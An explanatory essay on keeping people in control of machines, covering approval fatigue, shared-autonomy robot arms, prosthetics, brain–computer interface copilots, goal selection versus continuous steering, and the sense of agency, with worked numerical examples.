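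*Approval fatigue* is the usual name for when people stop paying attention because they have approved so many actions. Part of this has been measured. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

Tiredness is an inferred explanation for why people do worse. Someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and rest wouldn't change that expectation. Fast clickers also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the later group may include more people who never read the prompts. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the dangerous command at a random point and giving half of the testers a break just before it. If tiredness is the cause, the testers who had a break should do better.

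Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The pilots who missed conflicts flew only eight descents. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, and those who received ten approved slightly more overreach than those who received 18. Reducing the number of prompts would save time, but these results give little reason to think it would be enough to make people good at spotting the bad ones.

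## Continuous control with machine assistance

Someone steering a robot arm can judge and change a movement as it happens, whereas someone answering an approval prompt has to judge the action beforehand. But steering requires the person to keep watching and supplying commands. Engineers have tried to reduce that work by letting software help while the person continues to steer. How much control the person keeps depends on how the system combines their commands with the software's.

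### The control loop

A joystick user works in a loop. They push the stick, the arm moves, they see where it is heading, and they adjust the push, all within a fraction of a second.

Suppose the robot's hand moves at 20 centimetres a second towards a cup 40 centimetres away, and the person has aimed 10 degrees too far to the left. If they correct the error after half a second, the hand will have drifted only 1.7 centimetres off course. If nobody corrects it, the hand misses by about 7 centimetres and may hit the milk jug. The person doesn't have to aim well as long as they correct the error in time. They also don't have to know the cause, because the same correction works for a bad aim, a slipping joint or a cup that someone has moved.

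The loop breaks down when feedback arrives late. With a two-second delay, the arm would finish this reach just as the person saw it start. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, traces the term "shared control" to work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the early 1970s. Delays and poor views of the scene made it impractical to directly steer robots in space, and the robots weren't reliable enough to work alone.

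The number of adjustments a user can make at once also limits continuous control. Placing and turning a gripper in space takes six separate adjustments, and opening or closing it takes a seventh. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) describes the usual controls for people with motor impairments. A joystick handles two or three adjustments at once, switches in a headrest handle one or two, and a sip-and-puff tube, which the user breathes into, handles one. The user switches modes to reach the others.

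If the robot's hand drifts down and to the left, a sip-and-puff user has to correct one direction, switch modes and correct the other, while the error keeps growing unless they stop the arm. So for many of the people who most need a robot arm, mode switches interrupt continuous control. Gopinath notes that this kind of steering can be physically and mentally tiring.

### Inferring the goal and blending the commands

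In the usual form of shared autonomy, software repeatedly estimates what the person is trying to reach, works out its own command and blends it with the person's.

For the estimate, the program keeps a list of candidate goals and a probability for each. It updates them by Bayes' rule whenever the person moves the stick:

new P(g) ∝ P(input | position, g) × old P(g)

The middle term is the probability that the person would push the stick this way from the arm's current position if g were their goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

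In this example, the candidates are a mug, a glass and a bowl, all equally likely at first. The person pushes left. The program's model of the user gives that push a probability of 60% if they want the mug, 30% if they want the glass and 10% if they want the bowl. The table shows what happens if they make the same push three times, assuming for simplicity that these probabilities stay the same.

| | Mug | Glass | Bowl |
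|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one push | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After two | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| After three | 89% | 11% | Under 1% |

The mug's probability climbs quickly because the program counts each push as new evidence. A program that reads the joystick thirty times a second could count a single push many times and raise the mug's probability almost to 1 after one careless movement, unless its designer corrects for this.

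The program then turns the probabilities into a command. In *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions*, Jeon, Losey and Sadigh add up the directions to all the candidates, weighting each by its probability. If the mug is 10 centimetres to the left and the glass 10 centimetres to the right, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, the command points to a spot 6 centimetres to the left. At 50% each, it points midway between them, where there is nothing to pick up.

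For the last step, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, developed a general framework that they called policy blending, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) extended the work in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*. In its simplest form, the rule is

u = (1 − α)u_human + αu_machine

Here u is the command the arm receives and α is the machine's weight. At α = 0 the person has an ordinary joystick, and at α = 1 their input has no effect. *Arbitration* is the rule that sets these weights.

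The formula matters most when the two commands conflict. If the person pushes left at full strength and the machine's command is equally strong to the right, α = 0.3 gives 0.7 − 0.3, so the arm moves left at 0.4 of full speed. With α = 0.6, the result is 0.4 − 0.6, so the arm moves right at 0.2 of full speed even though the person is pushing left.

| Machine's weight α | Both push fully, in opposite directions | The person lets go | Push needed to hold the arm still |
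|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Left at 0.4 | Right at 0.3 | 43% of full |
| 0.5 | No movement | Right at 0.5 | 100% of full |
| 0.6 | Right at 0.2 | Right at 0.6 | 150%, which is impossible |

Letting go of the stick therefore doesn't stop the arm. As with a veto, the machine's plan goes ahead unless the person acts, but here they may have to keep pushing for as long as they disagree. At α = 0.6 they can slow the arm but can't stop it. Someone watching would see a person steering with a joystick whether or not that person could prevent the outcome.

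Many systems increase the machine's weight as the estimate of the goal becomes more certain. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is. Gopinath let users, some with spinal cord injuries, adjust the arbitration settings to suit themselves.

But a program can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction. Its commands also affect the evidence it uses, because the person reacts to an arm the program is partly moving. If someone tires of resisting a pull towards the glass, the program may treat their weaker push as a sign that they want the glass. Dragan and Srinivasa list this loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for shared control.

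### When the true goal isn't on the list

The candidate goals form an option set that the person usually can't see. Jeon and colleagues assume that the list is fixed and that the robot knows it beforehand. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) points out that the number of things a person could want is potentially infinite, while the robot reasons only about the goals on its list. The likely goals therefore have to be found before the robot can infer which one the person has in mind.

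Bayes' rule can't recover a goal that was left off the list, because its probability is zero and multiplying zero by new evidence leaves it at zero. Since the listed probabilities must add up to 1, a movement towards the missing goal counts in favour of whichever listed goal explains it best. Someone reaching for an unlisted spoon next to the mug could produce exactly the numbers in the table above.

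The 2021 paper *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* describes a user trying to open a drawer with a real robot arm whose known goals didn't include the drawer. A notepad lay next to the drawer, and both were in front of the robot, so the assistance seemed to work at first. But the program gradually assigned high confidence to the notepad as the user's goal. The user kept steering towards the drawer, the robot kept resisting, and neither made progress.

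When the system highlights three grasps, a person can see that the one they want is missing. If the list is hidden, they find out only when the arm starts to pull the wrong way. They may still be able to correct the movement then, if the machine's input isn't weighted too heavily.

The analysis by Jeon and colleagues can be used to estimate how hard it is for a person to escape the machine's pull toward a goal. In their formula, the pull grows with distance from the goal, like that of a stretched spring. Suppose the person's and machine's inputs have equal weight, the program is certain of its goal, and the person's strongest push matches the pull at 5 centimetres. The person then can't hold the arm more than 5 centimetres from that goal, even if it is the wrong one.

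The same pull helps a person whose goal the program has identified correctly. Jeon and colleagues prove that the arm will keep approaching the right goal until it is within a certain distance, however badly the person steers. If the farthest other candidate is 40 centimetres away, that distance is 10 centimetres when the program assigns the right goal a probability of 90%, and 35 centimetres when it assigns 60%. Strengthening this guarantee for clumsy users also makes it harder for anyone to steer away from a wrong goal.

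#### The joystick can leave things out too

Jeon and colleagues also changed what the joystick does. A program trained on demonstrations translates the joystick's two axes into coordinated movements of an arm with seven joints. While the person's goal is uncertain, the stick steers the arm towards one food or another. Once the program's estimate strongly favours the tofu, for example, the same stick movements control how the fork cuts or scoops it.

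To let people change their minds, the training rewards a translation in which each goal on the list has some push of the stick that leads towards it. But if someone puts down a new plate after training, there may be no push that moves the arm towards it, however smoothly the person can vary their input. Jeon and colleagues propose relating the new plate to a goal the program has already seen.

#### Giving control back, or changing the person's mind

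*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021) proposes a way to detect goals missing from the program's list. If the person's movements look like poor attempts at every listed goal, the program assumes the person has a new goal and gives them more control. It can later learn that goal. The method did much better than earlier ones when the goal was missing, and still performed well when it was listed.

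A tremor can also make a person's movements look like poor attempts at every possible goal. A program that can't tell a new goal from an unsteady hand might withdraw its help from the people who need it most.

Other software tries to change the person's goal. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), a user steers a robot arm to clear bottles from a table, while the program estimates which bottle is best to take and how willing the user is to switch. It uses both estimates to guide the user towards that bottle without losing their trust, because users aren't always right about which goal is best. If the user gives way, the outcome may match what they now intend, but the machine helped to produce that intention.

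### Helping before the goal is clear

A program that waits until it is confident about the user's goal gives no help early in the movement. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) developed a method that helps sooner by choosing actions that are useful for several goals at once.

For each candidate goal, the program estimates the total remaining cost if the arm takes a particular action now and then proceeds in the best way to that goal. It averages these costs using the current probabilities and picks the action with the lowest average:

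Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the probability of goal g, x is the arm's position, a is the machine's action and u is the person's input. Q_g is the cost if g is the goal.

Suppose the milk jug is in front of the arm, with the mug behind the jug on the left and the glass behind it on the right. The numbers below are the seconds needed to finish.

| Action now | If the goal is the mug | If it is the glass | Average at 50% mug | Average at 80% mug |
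|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 4 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Go right | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Lift over the jug | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the probability that the mug is the goal is 50%, the program lifts the arm, which is a good action for both goals though not the best for either. It turns left only once that probability passes 75%. The person gets help from the start, and the program doesn't commit them to either object while it is unsure.

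The method is called hindsight optimisation because it evaluates each action as if the true goal would become known immediately afterwards. This shortcut makes the calculation fast enough to respond to the user, but it also makes the program assign no value to an action that would only reveal the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* argues that the loss is small, since the shortcut has performed about as well in other fields as methods that deliberately gather information. Gopinath's software instead moves the robot to a position, or selects a control mode, where the person's next command will reveal more about their goal. If two objects are side by side, for instance, a command to move the arm sideways reveals a lot about which one the person wants, while a command to move it up reveals nothing.

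In a user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input under hindsight optimisation than when the program first predicted a goal and then blended its commands with theirs. But their ratings were mixed, because some disliked giving up control for speed. The method still depends on a list of goals, so if the list contains only the mug and the glass, it doesn't help someone who wants the spoon.

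### Assistance the person can feel

With blended commands, the person can push left while the arm goes right. Haptic shared control can prevent that mismatch. Motors in the handle turn the machine's command into a force on the person's hand. If only the handle's position steers the arm, the arm follows the person's hand, and they can overrule the machine by pushing harder. Lane-keeping systems in cars work the same way.

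The person's influence depends on how stiff the guidance is. If the handle pulls with 1 newton for every centimetre it is away from the machine's path, holding it 5 centimetres away takes 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. With guidance ten times as stiff, holding it there takes 50 newtons, roughly the weight of five litres, and few people could keep that up while steering precisely.

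Hagenow and colleagues describe several systems that use *virtual fixtures*, software limits that guide a movement along a path or keep it within a region. Some fixtures produce forces, while others override the person's input. In one surgical system, they guide the surgeon's needle during suturing. A stiff limit is useful for protecting a blood vessel, but dangerous if the software has the wrong location for the vessel. Some newer fixtures adjust over time when the guidance is wrong or the person's intended path changes.

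Force also lets the person feel immediately that the machine's command differs from theirs, in which direction and by how much, without reading anything or looking away from the task. But the person needs a hand that can feel and resist the force, and many of the people assistive arms are designed for don't have one.

### A prosthetic hand that steadies the grip

A person can also keep full control of the goal while a machine takes over one part of the movement. Zhuang, Sommer and colleagues (2019) tried this with a robotic hand in *Shared human-robot proportional control of a dexterous myoelectric prosthesis*. A myoelectric prosthesis responds to electrical activity in the user's remaining muscles. Their program translated that activity into the angles of several finger joints at once, so the fingers continuously followed the user's effort.

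The automation helped only with grasping, moving the fingers to increase their area of contact with the object. In both virtual and physical tests, people grasped objects successfully much more often and could hold them much longer. According to EPFL's *A smart artificial hand for amputees merges user and robotic control*, three amputees and seven other people took part.

The user still chose what to pick up, when to do it and how to shape the hand. The machine adjusted the fingers, which people with intact hands do largely without attention, so the user gave up little that they would have wanted to control. The machine also needed no list of goals, since the same adjustments help with a bottle or a phone. But the assistance is designed for someone who wants a firm hold on whatever they touch, which might be wrong if they only want to nudge a glass along the table.

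A more recent prosthesis from the University of Utah follows the same idea. Amplitude's *Mind and Machine Share Control in Next-Gen Prosthesis* explains that users don't have to concentrate on every movement because the hand makes some decisions automatically, much as people wrap their fingers around car keys without thinking about each finger.

### The AI copilot for brain signals

Machine help matters most when the person's own signal is very poor. An EEG cap sits on the scalp, so it needs no surgery, but its signal is much noisier than an implant's. Johannes Lee and colleagues at UCLA combined such a cap with AI "copilots" in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025). The study had four participants, one of them paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting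 User Intent* (2025).

In one task, participants steered a cursor to eight targets arranged in a circle and had to hold it on each for half a second. The paralysed participant's target hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it, which Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports as "almost four times".

In the other task, the participant's brain signals steered a robot arm horizontally above a table with four blocks and four crosses. With the copilot, a camera located the blocks and crosses, and the arm automatically picked up or put down a block when it came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross. The results table shows how many attempts to move a single block succeeded.

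| Participant | Without the copilot | With the copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 1 | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Unimpaired participant 2 | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Unimpaired participant 3 | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version, participants had to move all four blocks to the crosses in a set order. The paralysed participant did this in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't do it without it.

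#### How much of the success was the person's

The paralysed participant could not move even one block successfully without the copilot. His input was also necessary, because the copilot's rule for picking up a block didn't depend on which block he was supposed to move. If each single-block trial specified one of the four blocks and one of the four crosses, an arm that picked both at random would succeed once in 16 attempts, or about twice in 32. He succeeded ten times, which would be extremely unlikely by luck. So he had real influence over which block went where, while the copilot did the grasping and placing.

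That influence was narrow, though. There are 576 possible orders for moving four blocks to four crosses, so specifying one takes about 9 bits. He needed six and a half minutes to convey that much, which a mouse user could do in two seconds. The arm followed his signals continuously, but their effect was close to choosing blocks and crosses from a menu.

The spacing of the blocks helped him pick up the one he intended. Neighbouring blocks were at least 12 centimetres apart, so the zones where the arm would act by itself were well separated. On a crowded table, those zones would have overlapped, and he might have picked up the wrong object by passing over it. He could correct a misplaced block by picking it up again, but he couldn't adjust a grasp once the machine had begun it.

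The machine made some of the errors. In four of the paralysed participant's seven trials of the longer task, the copilot used a different rule that also took his steering direction into account. With this rule, the arm twice failed to place a block on a cross that he had reached, and once picked up the wrong block. A score based only on the final result would count these errors as his.

Credit for the cursor result is harder to divide between the person and the copilot. An experiment could test this by giving the copilot brain signals recorded while the person was aiming at a different target. If the cursor still hit the current target nearly as often, the copilot would be producing most of the hits, perhaps by exploiting some regularity in the task. If the hits fell to chance, the person's signals would be determining which target the cursor reached.

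Four people are also too few to show how many others could use the system. Lee and colleagues tested two more people with paraplegia for a day each, but couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. They note that other kinds of movement or thought might have worked. The paralysed participant had lost the use of his legs but not his arms, so he wouldn't need a robot arm for everyday tasks.

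### How far the evidence reaches

Small studies are normal in this field. Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers on shared control published between 2020 and 2024. In 41 of them, fewer than two people tried the system, which usually meant there was no formal user study. The other papers had a median of ten participants. Most experiments lasted less than an hour, so they provide little evidence about how people use a system after months of experience with it.

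The review also finds that many systems still work only in controlled settings, often with a fixed set of goals. Newer robot programs learn a wide range of movements from human demonstrations, and some let the person steer among them with a sketch, a spoken instruction or a small push on the arm. This could make the hidden list much longer. But in one such method, the person's input only changes which learned movements the program is likely to produce, so the person may still be unable to get a movement the program never learned. Hagenow and colleagues add that these programs are still unreliable outside the situations they were trained on.

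Over longer periods, people may also adapt their goals to whatever the machine does well. Hagenow and colleagues give the example of a robot that is good at making coffee but terrible at tea, whose owner ends up drinking more coffee. Because the owner would have asked for every cup, an experiment that checked only whether people got what they asked for would miss the change.

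## Experiments that compare goal selection with continuous control

When a person's signal is weak, a designer can use it to guide the whole movement or only to pick an end point, leaving the movement to software. Researchers on brain–computer interfaces call the first strategy *process control* and the second *goal selection*. Goal selection has done better in direct comparisons, but in those tasks the software's list already contained every goal the person was meant to choose.

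### Leaving the movement to software

*Brain–computer interfaces as new brain output pathways* (Wolpaw, 2007) makes the case for goal selection. People who steered a cursor with brain signals moved it slowly and jerkily, and their performance varied a lot between attempts. In one study the paper discusses, a person with electrodes in the brain's motor area reached the target with the cursor within seven seconds in 73% to 95% of trials, depending on the session. Even the successful movements were much slower and more variable than those of three people using a joystick.

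Wolpaw compared the best users in published studies and found little difference in control between implants and EEG caps. Most researchers had expected implants to give much better control, because an implant records the activity of single neurons, while an EEG cap records the blurred activity of many millions.

| | Implants (three studies) | EEG cap (one study) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach the target | 1.5–2.2 s | 1.9 s |
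| Size of the target, as a share of the workspace | 1.3–7.7% | 4.9% |
| Targets hit | 86–89% | 92% |

Wolpaw concluded that much of the trouble came from what the brain was being asked to do. When someone reaches for a cup, the cortex shares the work with the cerebellum, which keeps the movement smooth, and with the spinal cord, whose reflexes make many of the fast corrections. A brain-controlled cursor bypasses the spinal cord, so the cortex has to make those corrections itself. Software could make them instead, but only the person can supply the goal, so Wolpaw proposed taking the goal from the brain and leaving the rest to software. He thought this would also feel more natural, because the cortex normally delegates much of the work.

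These figures are from 2007, so they don't show how newer implants compare. Goal selection is also only partly like normal movement. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* distinguishes selecting a goal from *guidance control*, the ability to alter an action under way. People don't direct every muscle when they raise an arm, but they notice how the movement is going and can adjust it. Goal selection similarly leaves the details of the movement to the system, but it doesn't by itself let the user make such adjustments.

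Wolpaw had little direct evidence that goal selection worked better. He cited unpublished observations from two colleagues that people might spell faster and more reliably by selecting letters than by steering a cursor to them. But the two spelling systems used different brain signals, which could have explained the difference.

### One brain signal, two strategies

In *Goal Selection vs. Process Control in a Brain-Computer Interface*, Royer and He (2009) removed that problem by using the same signal for both strategies. Eight healthy young people, three of them trained and five new to such interfaces, controlled a cursor through an EEG cap. They did five tasks with similar signal processing, three using goal selection and two using process control.

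With goal selection, both the trained and untrained groups hit more targets per run, worked faster and conveyed more information per unit of time. Seven of the eight people were also more accurate. If the two strategies were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 7% of the time, so the accuracy result alone is suggestive but not conclusive. It is more convincing because every other measure also favoured goal selection.

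Since all eight people used both strategies, the experiment couldn't show how quickly a beginner would learn each one separately. Royer, Rose and He (2011) tested this in *Goal selection versus process control while learning to use a brain-computer interface* by randomly assigning 20 healthy young people to one strategy or the other for eight sessions. People using goal selection needed less training to improve their speed, accuracy and information rate. The best user from each group then did two more sessions with all the tasks mixed at random. Goal selection still performed better, though this comparison involved only two people.

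Shorter training matters to someone who tires easily or needs help putting on the cap. But eight sessions don't show which strategy would be better after years of practice. Steering leaves more room to improve because the person has more of the movement to learn.

### What a noisy signal can still do

The usual explanation is that a program can combine many poor readings into one good choice. Suppose a program reads the person's brain signal once a second and guesses "left" or "right" each time. If each guess independently has a 70% chance of being correct, the majority of nine guesses is correct 90% of the time. The program can then move the cursor straight to the target and keep it there.

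Noise doesn't always make steering worse, though. Suppose each guess moves the cursor one step, and the cursor only has to touch one of two targets, each four steps away on opposite sides. It reaches the correct target first 97% of the time, after an average of about nine guesses. This beats the majority vote because the cursor's position is a running tally of the guesses, so it takes more guesses to reach a target when they disagree.

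Noise becomes a problem when the cursor has to stay in one place. If it must remain on a small target for three guesses, and any wrong guess knocks it off, each attempt succeeds only 34% of the time. A robot's hand has to stop at the cup, line up with it and avoid the milk jug, and noise can spoil the movement at each step. If software takes over after the user chooses a goal, noise no longer affects those steps.

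Choosing among options doesn't guarantee accurate control. In *A scanning protocol for a sensorimotor rhythm-based brain-computer interface*, ten beginners used one brain signal to choose among four options. Their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, compared with 25% for random choice.

The fixed set of targets also helps the software. Taylor, Helms Tillery and Schwartz recorded from implants in monkeys that moved a cursor or a robot arm to one of eight targets. Every 30 milliseconds, they calculated how much information the path so far gave about the monkey's intended target. Most of that information arrived within the first second, and much of what followed was redundant. A program with a stored list of the eight targets could therefore have taken over early with little loss.

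But the later part of the movement was redundant only for identifying which of the eight targets the monkey wanted. If the monkey had wanted to stop between two targets, the first second might have looked much the same, and the rest of the path would have shown where it wanted to stop.

### Look at an object, imagine a movement, then confirm

For a robot arm, the software also has to work out what someone might want to do with each object. Dillen, Omidi and colleagues (2024), in *User Evaluation of a Shared Robot Control System*, tested an interface that does this with an EEG cap and a headset, which tracks the wearer's eyes and overlays menus on the room. Choosing an action takes five steps:

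1. The person looks at an object for two seconds.
2. The program uses the object's type, location and state to work out the available actions. It shows them in a menu above the object, each paired with a movement to imagine.
3. The person imagines the movement for the action they want, and keeps imagining it until the program has made the same guess five times.
4. The headset shows the action the program has settled on, and the person accepts or rejects it. If they reject it, they go back to imagining a movement.
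5. The robot carries out the accepted action, and the person can then look at another object.

The five guesses are weaker evidence than five independent guesses would be. Each uses two seconds of brain signal, and each window starts a quarter of a second after the previous one, so neighbouring guesses share most of their data and one lapse of attention can affect all five.

Dillen and colleagues developed the system over three rounds of testing with 3, 5 and then 12 able-bodied people. In the final round, participants told the robot either to hand them an object or to put it away. The objects were an orange, a Rubik's cube, a TV remote and a smartphone, mostly shown as holograms. In the last session, a real robot copied the virtual one, using cubes in place of the objects. A run failed if the person hadn't finished a set sequence of actions within 15 minutes. Participants completed an average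 of 83% of their runs.

The program's decisions were much worse than that suggests. Their accuracy, averaged over the two possible actions, was 52%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The person would need an average of two offers to get the action they wanted if a coin picked each one, and about 1.9 with 52% accuracy. On average, then, imagining the movement contributed almost nothing, and the person made the choice in the accept-or-reject step by rejecting wrong offers.

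This is approval, which worked badly for the software testers who saw dangerous commands. Approval is easier here because the person already knows which action they want and only has to check whether the program's offer matches it. The testers had to judge a command they might never have thought of.

Dillen and colleagues also let participants pick from the same menus by looking at a button for two seconds. Everyone completed every run this way, and faster than with brain signals. Participants rated eye tracking better on 11 of 26 questions and no worse on the others. Those who used it first also reported less mental fatigue at the midpoint of the final session, but those who started with brain signals had also sat through a calibration run, which participants described as the most demanding part of the study.

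The comparison shows how much the result depends on the channel a person uses to choose from the same menu. Participants selected options in both versions, so it can't show how well they would have steered the arm.

### Grasping objects with a mouse

Machine assistance can help even when the operator uses a mouse, which gives a far cleaner signal than an EEG cap. In *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping*, Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues (2012) compared four strategies with 48 people who used a screen and a mouse to operate a remote robot over a wireless link. The strategies ranged from direct, real-time control of the gripper's position and angle to a strategy in which the robot planned the grasp and the motion, and the operator only adjusted or confirmed the plan. People grasped more objects and caused fewer unwanted collisions with the more automated strategies.

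A more likely explanation here than noise in the input is that the operator has to make the gripper's six adjustments with a mouse that moves in only two directions, and judge them all from a screen. A planner can calculate an angle that the operator would otherwise find by trial and error.

In the more automated strategies, operators could adjust a suggested grasp as well as choose one. If they saw the gripper heading for the wrong part of an object, they could change the plan before the robot carried it out. The study is therefore stronger evidence for machine suggestions that people can edit than for a fixed list.

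Leeper's experiment also changed two things at once, since the robot both proposed the grasp and planned the motion. A system can reduce the person's work without proposing anything. *A Comparison of Remote Robot Teleoperation Interfaces for General Object Manipulation* (Kent, Saldanha and Chernova, 2017) examined free-form control, constrained positioning and point-and-click control in a web interface for the same kind of work. Comparing the first two tests how much people gain from having fewer adjustments to make while they still specify the position themselves, which is a narrower question than the one Leeper's experiment addressed.

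### A switch without a menu

In the brain-signal experiments, goal selection also replaced steering with a discrete choice. *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2018) changed the form of the input but left the person in control of the movement. Participants drove a real wheelchair along a straight path by imagining a right-hand movement.

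In the continuous mode, the chair moved forward as long as the person imagined the hand movement. To stop it, they turned to another mental task, such as repeatedly subtracting 13. In the switch mode, imagining the hand movement once started the chair and imagining it again stopped it. Between switches, the person did the other mental task.

In both modes, the person decided where to start and stop rather than choosing from a machine-generated list of destinations. Neither mode was proportional control in the strict sense, because a stronger signal didn't make the chair go faster.

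Fifteen able-bodied people took part, but five couldn't produce a clear enough signal in the first session and dropped out. The other ten had to cross three forward sections as fast as possible and stay still for 60 seconds in each of two stop sections. They could repeat the course in each mode, and the researchers counted the better attempt.

| | Continuous | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to cross a forward section (fastest possible: 11 s) | 42.2 s | 15.5 s |
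| Average time stopped in a stop section (goal: 60 s) | 42.5 s | 24.4 s |
| Combined score, from 0 to 1 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

The switch was much better for moving and much worse for staying still. Overall, the two modes scored about the same. People reported similar workloads with both, and four of the seven who answered the preference question chose the continuous mode.

Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues attribute the difference to the effects of false activations. A brief false signal moves the chair a few centimetres in continuous mode, but in switch mode it starts the chair, which keeps going until the person manages to switch it off. People using the switch took an average of about 3.5 seconds to stop after hearing that they had entered a stop section. The chair takes five to six seconds to travel a metre, so it moved roughly 65 centimetres in that time.

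So discrete input has no general advantage over continuous input, at least for this chair. This makes it more likely that goal selection performed better in the cursor experiments because software made the movement, rather than because the person made discrete choices. The evidence is indirect, since the tasks and the people differed.

A wheelchair can also use goal selection. Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues call commands such as "take me to the kitchen" high-level navigation, and commands such as "move forward" low-level. They accept that picking a destination may be less work, but they chose low-level commands because they let the user steer around an obstacle or change course when something in the room changes. On some chairs, even low-level commands are coarse. Each one produces a fixed turn of 45 degrees or an advance of one metre, and the user can't stop halfway.

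### Unlisted goals and changes of mind

In the cursor experiments, a hit meant reaching the target the experimenter had set. In Lee's copilot study, the researchers also told participants which blocks to move. Hit rates therefore measure how well the outcome matched the instruction, and the instruction always named something the software could recognise.

Suppose goal selection reaches a listed goal 90% of the time, and steering reaches any goal 60% of the time. Selection is then better only if the list contains the person's goal more than two-thirds of the time. If the list contains it half the time, for example, selection succeeds in only 45% of attempts. All these experiments tested only the case where the list always contains the person's goal.

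The break-even point depends heavily on how well the person can steer unaided. For the paralysed participant in the copilot study, even a poor list of options would have been better than steering unaided, but someone who can use a joystick well has less to gain and more to lose by choosing from a list.

How well selection works also depends on the task. Letters, a space and a few punctuation marks are enough to write almost any sentence, so a person who spells by selection rarely needs an option that isn't listed. No similar list covers everything people do with objects. In Dillen and colleagues' task, for example, someone who wanted to turn the smartphone over or pass it to a friend had no way to request that.

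This may be one reason to keep developing continuous control even where selection scores better. Bin He worked on both cursor experiments. *Continuous Three-Dimensional Control of a Virtual Helicopter* (Doud, Lucas and colleagues, 2011), published the same year as the second, describes a system he helped to build. Three trained people flew a virtual helicopter with EEG signals, which the program turned into forces on the helicopter at every step of the simulation. The researchers wanted control that was continuous and accurate but still left the user a high level of autonomy. The study had too few participants to show how many other people could learn to use the system.

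Changes of mind are harder to study with a cursor, because a two-second movement leaves little time to reconsider. A robot arm might take 20 seconds, long enough for someone to decide they want the glass instead of the mug. Without a cancel command, a person using goal selection then has to wait for the arm to finish before choosing again.

An experimenter could test both problems by making the target jump partway through the movement in some trials and appear where the software has no listed goal in others. Giving only some of the goal-selection users a cancel command would show how much of any disadvantage comes from choosing a goal and how much from being unable to interrupt the movement.

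A cancel command is hard to make reliable for people with noisy signals. If the program falsely detects "cancel" in 5% of seconds, it will interrupt 64% of 20-second movements. Dillen and colleagues put the accept-or-reject step before the movement so that the person wouldn't need to cancel during it. This avoids false interruptions, but someone who notices a problem after accepting has to let the robot finish.

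## Whether operators feel in control

Most of the comparisons so far counted hits, grasps or mistakes. They don't measure the sense of agency, which is how far the person felt in charge. This feeling matters because someone may give up on a robot arm that seems to act without them, however well it works. The experiments also give designers good reasons not to treat the feeling as evidence that a person still has control.

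### Ratings and intentional binding

The most direct way to measure whether operators feel in control is to ask them. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had people rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" on a five-point scale. Ratings are easy to collect, but *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises the risk that people give the answer they think the researcher wants. People can also infer an answer from the set-up. Someone who knows the autopilot chose the turn may report little control without having felt anything in particular.

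An indirect measure of people's sense of agency uses time perception. When people press a button and hear a tone shortly afterwards, they tend to judge the press as later than it was and the tone as earlier, so the two seem closer together. Psychologists call this *intentional binding*, and many treat stronger binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

Barlas and Obhi (2013), in *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency*, measured it with a clock whose hand went round once every 2.5 seconds. Participants pressed a button whenever they liked, and a tone followed 200 milliseconds later. They then reported where the hand had been, either at the press or at the tone. In other blocks they only pressed, or only heard a tone, which showed how far off their timing was without the other event. These are the averages for 23 people when they could press any of seven buttons:

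| Event judged | On its own | When the tone followed the press | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 58.2 ms too early | 11.3 ms too early | 46.9 ms later |
| Tone | 117.4 ms too early | 137.7 ms too early | 20.3 ms earlier |

The two shifts add up to about 67 milliseconds of binding. The clock's 60 positions were about 42 milliseconds apart, so the total effect is less than two positions and shows up only in averages over many trials.

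Other researchers leave out the clock and ask people to estimate the interval. A shorter estimate then counts as stronger binding.

### The dispute over what binding measures

The case for using binding as a measure of agency is based on comparisons with involuntary movements. A magnetic pulse to the brain can make a finger move without the person intending it. According to *Beyond the “urge to move”*, binding doesn't occur with these movements, which suggests that it depends on acting voluntarily.

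Critics think binding depends on seeing one event as the cause of another, whoever or whatever caused it. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early comparisons had faulty methods, and that later experiments found similar binding when nobody intended the action or its effect. Any effect of intention was small. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* reports that binding occurs whenever cause and effect are linked, even when researchers control for agency and intention.

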